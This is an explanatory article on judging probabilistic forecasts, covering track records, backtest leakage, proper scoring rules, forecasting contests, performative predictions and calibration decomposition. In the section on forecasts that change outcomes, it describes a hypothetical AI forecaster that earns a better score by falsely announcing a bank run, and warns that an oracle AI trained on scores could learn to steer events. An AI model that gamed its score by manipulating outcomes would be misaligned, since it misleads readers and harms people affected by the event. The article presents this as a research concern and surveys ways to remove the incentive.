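# Judging probabilistic forecasts by scoring rules and track records

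## Why a single forecast cannot be checked

A probabilistic forecast answers a precisely worded question about the future with a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain in Boston tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails this year. Weather services issue such forecasts every day, and insurers use them to set premiums. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price of a contract serves as a forecast. In recent years researchers have also asked large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to estimate the probabilities of future events.

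A question is settled, or "resolved" on forecasting platforms, once someone has established the outcome and recorded it as yes or no. A forecaster's track record is all of their recorded forecasts on settled questions. Anyone deciding how far to trust a forecaster has to start from that record, because a single forecast gives almost nothing to check.

### Proofs and forecasts

Mathematical proof is the best case for checking. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs as code in a program called a proof assistant, whose small core program, the kernel, verifies every step. If even one step lacks justification, the file fails to compile (Coretto 2026, *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*). The result is immediate and the same on every machine that runs the same software. In principle, the length of the proof makes no difference. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's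 Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the AI model Claude took about eleven days to write a proof of that theorem for Lean, the proof assistant most widely used by mathematicians. The proof has no unproved gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who distrusts Claude can still accept the theorem, since the kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it.

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%, because the forecast also gives a 30% chance that the event won't happen. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% rule anything out, so only they can fail on a single event. *Prequential probability* (2009), a mathematical paper on how to test forecasters, counts it as disagreement between forecasts and outcomes when an event picked out beforehand and given probability zero happens. One event cannot refute even a forecast of 1%, since a person who gives 1% to each of a hundred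 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) calls a set of forecasts calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Ten forecasts of 70% add up to seven, and seven of the events may well happen. For a single forecast of 70%, the sum is 0.7, but the number of events that happen is either zero or one. A single forecast can therefore be close to calibrated only if it is near 0% or 100%.

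In May 2011, Barack Obama described the intelligence behind the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks whether that outcome justified the 55%. It is hard to see how it could, since advisers who had said 30% and 90% could each claim that the outcome fitted their forecast.

### Ten forecasts of 70%

Several forecasts together are easier to check than one. If a forecaster gives 70% to ten unrelated events, and events of this kind happen seven times in ten, the number that happen follows the binomial distribution. There are 120 ways to choose seven events out of ten, and each has probability 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, with a factor of 0.7 for each event that happens and 0.3 for each that does not. The chance that exactly seven happen is therefore 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or 26.7%. The table gives the chance of every count in this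 case, and also if the forecaster is badly wrong and each event has only a 50% chance of happening.

| Events that happen, out of ten | Chance if such events happen 70% of the time | Chance if they happen 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 23.3% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| 3 or fewer | 1.1% | 17.2% |

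Seven is the most likely count for the sound forecaster, but some other count occurs nearly three times in four. Counts of five (10.3%) and nine (12.1%) are both unremarkable. A count of seven also favors the sound forecaster over coin tossing by only about 2.3 to 1, because coin tosses produce it 11.7% of the time.

Of the ten 70% forecasts in which seven events happened, the three whose events did not happen were not mistakes. A forecaster who is right to say 70% will collect such cases, and the record gives no reason to rate any of the ten forecasts below the others, since all ten gave the same probability. The outcomes are evidence about the forecaster's practice of saying 70%. Höltgen similarly holds that good probabilities let us predict how many events in a set will happen, but not which ones. We therefore have to judge the forecaster, or the method that produced the forecasts, and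 can judge any single number only through them.

The ten questions in this example need to be unrelated. If they all depend on the same election, the forecaster has in effect made one forecast ten times, and all ten may fail together.

### What this kind of checking costs

Unlike checking a proof with a kernel, checking forecasts against their outcomes requires many questions, must wait until those outcomes are known, and gives only a probable verdict.

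Judging forecasters takes many questions because each outcome reveals little. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe every outcome as "a single draw" from the uncertainty that the forecast tries to express. Dawid discusses a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals the share of wins will very probably lie between 74% and 76%, and over 100 deals between about 66% and 82%. On one deal it can only be 0% or 100%, so Dawid rejects as misconceived the margin of error of 12% to 99% that some critics of statistical tools for predicting violence had calculated for a single deal. Comparing two forecasters often takes hundreds of questions or more, depending on how far apart they are.

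Delay is a separate problem, and asking more questions does not remove it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the gold standard as putting open questions to the forecaster, waiting until they settle, and then scoring the answers. They note that this can take months or years. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the start of October 2025, chose only questions that would settle by the end of December, and recorded the outcomes in mid-January 2026. The process took three and a half months even for these short-horizon questions, and for a question about 2040 the wait lasts until 2040.

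Even after the wait, the verdict can be wrong. Suppose someone dismisses any forecaster for whom five or fewer of ten 70% events happen. By the table, this rule dismisses a sound forecaster 15% of the time and keeps 38% of forecasters whose events each had only a 50% chance. A longer record shrinks both errors, but no finite record eliminates them, because a forecaster can be lucky or unlucky for a long time.

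### What a usable record requires

A long record is worth little if the forecaster or record keeper could have distorted it. The most important conditions are that forecasts are worded exactly, fixed before the outcome, and all included in the record, and that outcomes are judged honestly.

A forecast first needs an exactly worded question, because a vague question has no outcome to compare the forecast with. Even "Will it rain tomorrow?" leaves open how much rain counts and where someone measures it. One question in the study by Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a particular list, under either of two numbered executive orders, between two dates in UTC. Two strangers could settle that question the same way. But a question's written rules can still differ from what readers take it to ask. Similarly, a proof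 assistant's kernel certifies that a formal statement follows but, as Coretto stresses, cannot check whether that statement expresses what the author meant.

Polymarket, a large prediction market, shows how often wording leads to open disputes. A proposed outcome there becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal challenges to 1,634 of the 529,408 markets whose dispute history they could see, or 0.31%. Across their whole sample, 0.4% of markets ended in something other than a clear yes or no, such as a 50–50 split or a void. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with no identifiable source for the outcome had about five times the odds of those that relied on an automatic data feed.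 These associations may not be causal, since hard subjects may well attract both hard wording and disputes. The overall dispute rate may be low partly because the sample includes a great many routine contracts, such as bets on cryptocurrency prices over 15 minutes, about which there is little to argue. Some unchallenged markets may also have settled incorrectly.

The forecast must also be recorded before anyone who could influence it knows the outcome. Because waiting for outcomes is slow, researchers often test AI systems on past questions and try to hide the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers still leak. A search engine limited to pages from before December 2018 still prominently displayed the virology institute in Wuhan, which became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test written in 2025 includes only settled questions,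 and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

A small leak of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast part of the way toward the true outcome. Suppose an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that happened. It misses by 0.6, and a common scoring formula squares the miss to get a penalty of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no one can tell from the scores alone how much of a good result came from leakage, because a model legitimately knows more about the period just before its training data ends. Four of the five leading models they examined showed the usual warning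 sign of leakage even on questions whose answers the models could not have seen. The easiest protection is a forecast dated before the event.

A track record should include every forecast, because leaving some out can make it look better than it is. Suppose that only five of the ten events forecast at 70% happened. If the forecaster drops three of the failures, five of the remaining seven events happened, or 71%, and the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated. Omissions can also distort a record unintentionally when someone assembles the questions afterwards. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company that closes early in 2025 soon disappears from the news, so someone writing questions from later news reports will rarely ask about its revenue that autumn, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question.

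### Settlement, annulment and error

Settling questions honestly takes more work than it seems, and Bosse and colleagues measured how much goes wrong. They built a system of AI agents that search the web, draft questions and filter them. The system kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then settled each question, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided when the three disagreed. The agents settled 436 questions yes and 1,058 no. They annulled the other five, striking them from the record because no valid answer was available.

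An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. Two outcomes were wrong, one in each direction, and two questions had received an answer when they should have been annulled. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data and two because the sources named in the question did not publish the figure it asked about. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions need annulment (with a 95% range of 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the automatic settlement is wrong 4.9% of the time (1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above three and four in 100 because the calculation assumes at the start that any rate is equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one good case and one bad one to the sample.

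Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, and conclude that their own questions are at least as sound. The range around their estimate includes the Metaculus figure, so it doesn't show that their questions are better. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions deserved annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five.

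The hardest questions to settle were those where something obscure had not happened. A lack of news reports is enough to show that America has not attacked Greenland, but it is weak evidence that no names have been added to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, so checking the whole set would take about 325 hours. A forecaster should not help to score its own forecasts, but Gemini 3 Pro settled most of the questions and was also the best forecaster on them. The forecasts used evidence gathered months before the questions were settled, which limits the risk of bias but does not remove it.

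Errors of this size hardly matter for forecasts near the middle of the scale, but they do serious damage to confident ones. If two outcomes in every hundred are recorded the wrong way round, events that happen 70% of the time will appear to happen 69% of the time, and events that happen 99% of the time will appear to happen 97% of the time. A forecaster who rightly said 99% will then seem to fail three times as often as the forecast implied.

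### Whether there is a true probability

All this compares forecasts with outcomes. The 70% cannot simply be compared with the event's true probability, because philosophers and statisticians have never agreed on what that would be for an event that occurs only once. Dawid surveys the proposed definitions. On the personal view, 70% describes the odds at which the forecaster would bet, and two forecasters with different information can properly give different numbers. On the frequency view, it is the share of cases in which the event would happen over endless repetitions under identical conditions, but elections and wars cannot be repeated in this way. Others define it as a propensity, a tendency built into the situation itself, but give little guidance on how to measure it.

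People usually judge a single forecast by looking at similar cases, but the result depends on which cases count as similar. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be his failure rate on other exams, or the failure rate of other students in statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Höltgen concludes that a probability always belongs to a method of prediction, which uses some facts about the situation and ignores the rest, rather than to the event itself.

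Forecasts can be scored without settling the dispute. Dawid judges probabilities by the outcomes, without assuming that true probabilities exist. He also proposed a related rule, which *Prequential probability* adopts, that a test should use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of the strategy that produced the forecasts. The rule therefore suits human or machine forecasters whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Even someone who believes in true probabilities has to test forecasts against outcomes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) accepts that the probability for an individual case typically cannot be known, but shows how data can refute a model meant to supply it. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. True probabilities, if they exist, would have the lowest possible expected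 score. So if a rival model demonstrably achieves a lower score on the same kind of case, the first model's probabilities were not the true ones.

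## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasters who know the formula may be tempted to report the probability they expect to score best instead of the one they believe. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this requirement in its modern form in 1956.

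A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score, calculated with their own probability for the event, by stating that probability. It is strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score.

### Two proofs

Suppose a forecaster judged by the Brier score believes an event has probability q and states p. If the event happens, which the forecaster expects with probability q, the penalty is the squared gap (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

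q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is smallest only when p = q, so stating q is the only best choice. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.22 for saying 60% or 80%, and 0.30 for saying 100%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) relies on this proof in a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions from prediction markets.

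Even a forecaster who reports the true probability has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, because the outcomes are uncertain. On events with a 95% chance, the expected penalty is only 0.0475. Average scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It equals ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so p = q is again the only best choice. A forecaster who believes 70% expects −0.61 from reporting 70% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. Reporting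 100% gives an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance the event won't happen.

### One confident miss

Both rules reward honesty, but they treat mistakes very differently. The table shows the scores when the event does not happen.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
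| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so raising a forecast from 99% to 100% adds almost nothing to the penalty for a miss. The log score has no lower limit. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% lowers the score for a miss by 2.3 points, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% lowers it by another 2.3.

Suppose one forecaster says 99% on every question in a set and another says 90%. Each time an event happens, the bolder forecaster gains a little on the other, but one miss cancels the gains from about 17 successes under the Brier score and about 24 under the log score. If 95% of the events happen, the bolder forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.0491 against 0.0500) but the worse average log score (−0.240 against −0.215). Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently like this even with unlimited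 data. A forecaster who said 95% every time would beat both under either rule.

The choice of rule therefore affects real rankings. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. The two differ most at tiny probabilities. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) suggests the log score for alarm systems, where false certainty may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

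### A convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and all of them have the same structure. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability q, with the sign of the Brier penalty reversed so that higher is better for every rule. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward throughout. It is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.25 at q = 0.5.

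McCarthy and later Leonard Savage, in 1971, connected proper rules with convex curves. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which a journal published in 2007, proved a general version. For yes-or-no events, and leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when some convex function G, with slope G′, produces its two scores:

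- if the event happens, G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p);
- if it does not, G(p) − pG′(p).

G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1, gives the Brier score, which is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q times the upper score plus (1 − q) times the lower one, which simplifies to G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the forecaster cannot expect more than G(q), the expected score for stating q. The gap between the line and the curve at q is the expected loss in score from stating p instead of q.

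Conversely, under any proper rule the honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of q. For any fixed statement p, the expected score is a straight line in q. The honest forecaster's expected score at each q is the highest value among these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

### Matching a rule to decisions

Misreporting a probability lowers the forecaster's expected score the most where the expected-score curve bends most sharply. The designer of a rule can therefore choose which errors it penalizes most, and the practical way to choose is to consider who will use the forecast.

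Suppose a shop owner can spend $1,000 on sandbags that would prevent $10,000 of flood damage. Buying them saves money on average if the chance of a flood is above 10%. Owners with different costs have different thresholds, but this one would buy the sandbags at a forecast of either 20% or 90%. A scoring rule that counted only this owner's losses would be proper but not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it gives the same score to forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

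The Brier score is twice the average loss of a public forecast's users when their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the damage that acting would prevent is 1, a user who pays c to act has threshold c. When a forecaster says p and no flood comes, every user with a threshold below p has wasted c, and the average loss over all users is p²/2. When the flood does come, every user with a threshold above p has lost 1 − c by failing to act, and the average loss is (1 − p)²/2. Each average is half the Brier penalty.

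The log score is the same sum with each threshold c weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%, so the log score suits people who act on small chances or need near-certainty. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of this kind.

An even spread of thresholds can describe real decisions poorly. Medical statisticians have complained that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) respond by averaging only over the plausible range. Guidelines for prescribing tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, for instance, use risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of cancer risk, one of which they had tuned to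 a 2% threshold. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score within the range that matters for treatment, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The comparison used a single dataset, and the restricted score ignores errors that don't affect decisions within the range, so a forecaster judged by it has no reason to distinguish 10% from 50%.

Accuracy, the share of cases in which a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, is the best-known single-threshold rule. It makes sense only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. More than half the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, and fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that accuracy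 ignores differences between forecasts on the same side of 50%. Averaging forecasts of 30% and 80% gives 55%, and multiplying their odds gives 63%, but accuracy treats the two results as identical.

### Rules that reward the wrong report

The linear score equals the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. This score is improper because forecasters can expect to score higher by misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who believes 70% and states p expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises until p reaches 100%. The expected score is 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%. Anyone whose belief is above 50% does best to state 100%, and anyone below 50% does best to state 0%, so the forecasts no longer show who was nearly sure and who was almost undecided. Penalizing the absolute difference between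 forecast and outcome, rather than its square, has the same effect.

A score calculated from a proper rule can also be improper. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which express the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that these ratios are generally improper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

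A more damaging case comes from earthquake research. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasting models on future earthquakes, has ranked some of them by a parimutuel gambling score. The score treats each probability as a bet and shares out the stakes among the models. If p̄ is the average of all the models' forecasts, a model that says p earns p/p̄ − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if not. Serafini and colleagues derive the expected reward when the true probability is q:

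(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

A model's expected reward is therefore positive when its forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the average forecast, and it grows as the model's forecast moves further from that average. Suppose the chance of an earthquake in some area is 0.1%, and three models forecast 0.1%, 0.3% and zero. The average forecast is 0.133%. The zero forecast is four times as far below the average as the correct one, so its expected reward is four times as large, even though it rules out an event that can happen.

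Serafini and colleagues prove that the parimutuel gambling score is proper with two competing models and improper with three or more. Even the two-model version fails when researchers use it to compare several models one by one with a common reference. In one calculation, the true probability was 0.1% in each of 10,000 areas, a rival model gave a third of that probability, and the reference model gave five times the true probability. The comparison favored the rival with probability 33% and the correct model with probability below 0.01%, and was otherwise inconclusive. The Brier and log scores avoid the problem because one model's score does not depend on the other models' forecasts.

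Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to judging forecasters by their trading profit on prediction markets, because profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. Suppose two traders both give an event a 60% chance when a contract on it costs 50 cents. One stakes a fifth of their money and the other stakes all of it. If the event doesn't happen, the first loses 20% and the second loses everything, though their forecasts were the same. Profit can also hide differences between forecasts, since a trader who believes 55% and one who believes 95% earn the same if each buys one contract at that price. They cite an experiment in which six leading AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost money on the exchange Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8%, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute this difference to the use of profit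 as a measure.

One benchmark subtracts the AI system's Brier penalty from the market price's penalty on the same question. If the price was 60%, the system's forecast was 80% and the event happened, the result is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The measure remains proper as long as the system cannot move the price.

### Contests with one winner

A proper rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score, but in most contests forecasters want to finish first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict a single event. The first believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which by their own estimate has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports any number above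 90%, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance.

In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast the US college basketball tournament. Landgraf told Kaggle that the method was to model both the games and the rivals' likely entries, then search for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Large contests can further discourage honest forecasts. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), entrants in such contests do best to bet on particular outcomes, and the winner is someone who guessed right by luck. First place is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it appears, and the winning entry is a poor guide to the probabilities, although all the entries taken together come close to them. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) also finds dishonest reporting in larger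 contests, but identifies conditions under which reports remain nearly honest.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead, in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with their own proper score and falls with the average score of the others. If two forecasters report 80% and 90%, and a Brier-type rule scores them between 0 and 1, the first has a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't.

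With a single event, the prize goes almost at random. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. Reporting honest probabilities remains the best strategy in this version only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

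### When a forecast changes the outcome

The proofs of propriety hold q fixed while the forecaster chooses p. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out. Published forecasts can violate it by changing q. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast can change what investors do.

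Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what a forecaster gains in such cases. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. A forecast is honest if it remains correct after publication, that is, if f(p) = p. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score instead satisfies

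p − f(p) = s(p − ½),

where s is the slope of f, the number of points by which the event's probability rises when the forecast rises by one point. This holds unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%. If s is positive, the forecaster gains by exaggerating away from 50%. Suppose that 80% would be an honest forecast, and that raising the forecast by ten points raises the event's probability by two. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%. It lifts the probability to 82% and lowers the expected penalty from 0.160 to 0.154, and readers get a number that is eight points too high.

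The more a forecast influences the outcome, the worse the results. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react by deciding whether to withdraw their money. The paper's formula for this reaction allows three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies the Brier score to that formula.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
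|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score should announce that a bank run is certain. The announcement is false, but it makes a run very likely, so the forecast will probably score well. The bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can influence events, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at the edge of the scale. In their simulation of 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the stated probabilities and the actual ones averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The situations were artificial,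 and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts influence events. The concern matters most for oracles, a proposed kind of AI that would only answer questions and make forecasts, because training one on a proper score could teach it to steer events.

Changing the rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. These rules require very uneven stakes, and might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy about probabilities near two-thirds but a few cents for accuracy about probabilities near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee such closeness. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model where users can also audit the forecaster. Another approach trains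 the system to adjust its forecast to the outcomes while treating their probabilities as given. Under suitable conditions this leads to honest forecasts, though chance may decide whether the bank's forecast settles at 10% or at 90%.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues imagine an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the infections and any other forecast allows them, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none, since neither depends on what officials decide.

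Ordinary proper scoring rules do not reliably reward two such forecasts, even when both are correct, because the forecaster can influence which one gets tested. If one policy has a predictable result and the other does not, the forecaster may gain by steering officials toward the predictable one, even if it is worse for the public. Boeken and colleagues show that the scoring can work if it accounts for how much the officials value each result. Short horizons are a simpler protection because they leave people little time to react. Sealing a forecast until the outcome is known is another simple protection, but then no one can use the forecast to decide what to do.

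## What a calibration record shows and what it leaves out

Forecasters are calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability they state. Calibration lets people act on the stated numbers directly. For example, a shop owner who should buy sandbags whenever the chance of a flood is above 10% can apply that threshold to a calibrated forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that no other rule based on the forecast alone does better.

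### Building a calibration chart

A calibration chart, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, compares stated probabilities with what happened. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the idea to tables that meteorologists compiled in 1920.

A calibration chart groups forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one dot for each bin. The dot's horizontal position is the average forecast in the bin, and its vertical position is the share of the events that happened. If a bin holds 20 forecasts averaging 74%, and 13 of the events happened, its dot goes at 74% across and 65% up. A calibrated forecaster's dots lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's dots fall below the diagonal where the forecasts are high and above it where they are low. Many charts add a row of bars showing the number of forecasts in each bin, since a dot based on five forecasts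 means very little.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

A forecaster can have a perfect calibration chart without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, and 50 of the events happen. The first always says 50%. The second says 80% on half the questions, where 40 events happen, and 20% on the other half, where 10 happen. The third splits the questions the same way but says 95% and 5%.

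In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate these cases. For each question, let p be the stated probability, f the share of events that happened among all questions given the same p, and b the base rate over the whole record. Then

Brier score = b(1 − b) + average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)².

The first term is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The second is calibration error. The last is discrimination, which grows as the events given different probabilities turn out to have different frequencies. (Murphy called it "resolution".)

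| Forecaster | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% for events that happen 20% of the time, is badly overconfident but far more useful.

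Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation. The third forecaster, for example, has a score of 0.1825. Replacing each forecast with how often the event happened after it, 80% for 95% and 20% for 5%, lowers the score to 0.16. Replacing every forecast with the base rate gives 0.25. Calibration error is the difference between the original and corrected scores, 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225, and discrimination is the difference between the base-rate and corrected scores, 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

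The same subtraction works for any scoring rule. With the log score written as a penalty, the three numbers are 0.640, 0.500 and 0.693. Under this score, overconfidence cancels 73% of the third forecaster's discrimination, compared with 25% under the Brier score.

Discrimination in Murphy's formula ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not has the highest possible discrimination. Anyone who knew to reverse these forecasts could use them to predict every outcome correctly. As given, though, on the 100 questions above, the calibration error would be 1 and the Brier score 0.25 + 1 − 0.25 = 1, the worst possible.

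One reason to compare scores only on the same questions is that some kinds of question have more uncertain outcomes than others. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that 24.0% of weather contracts and 41.3% of sports contracts on the exchange Kalshi settled yes. A forecaster who knew only those base rates would get a Brier score of 0.182 on weather and 0.242 on sports.

### The split on real forecasts

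*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* applies a similar split to rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in 2016. One set of forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a leading weather model 52 times with small variations and counts how many runs produce rain.

| Forecast | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
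|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.244 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.244 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Statistical model of local data | 0.244 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

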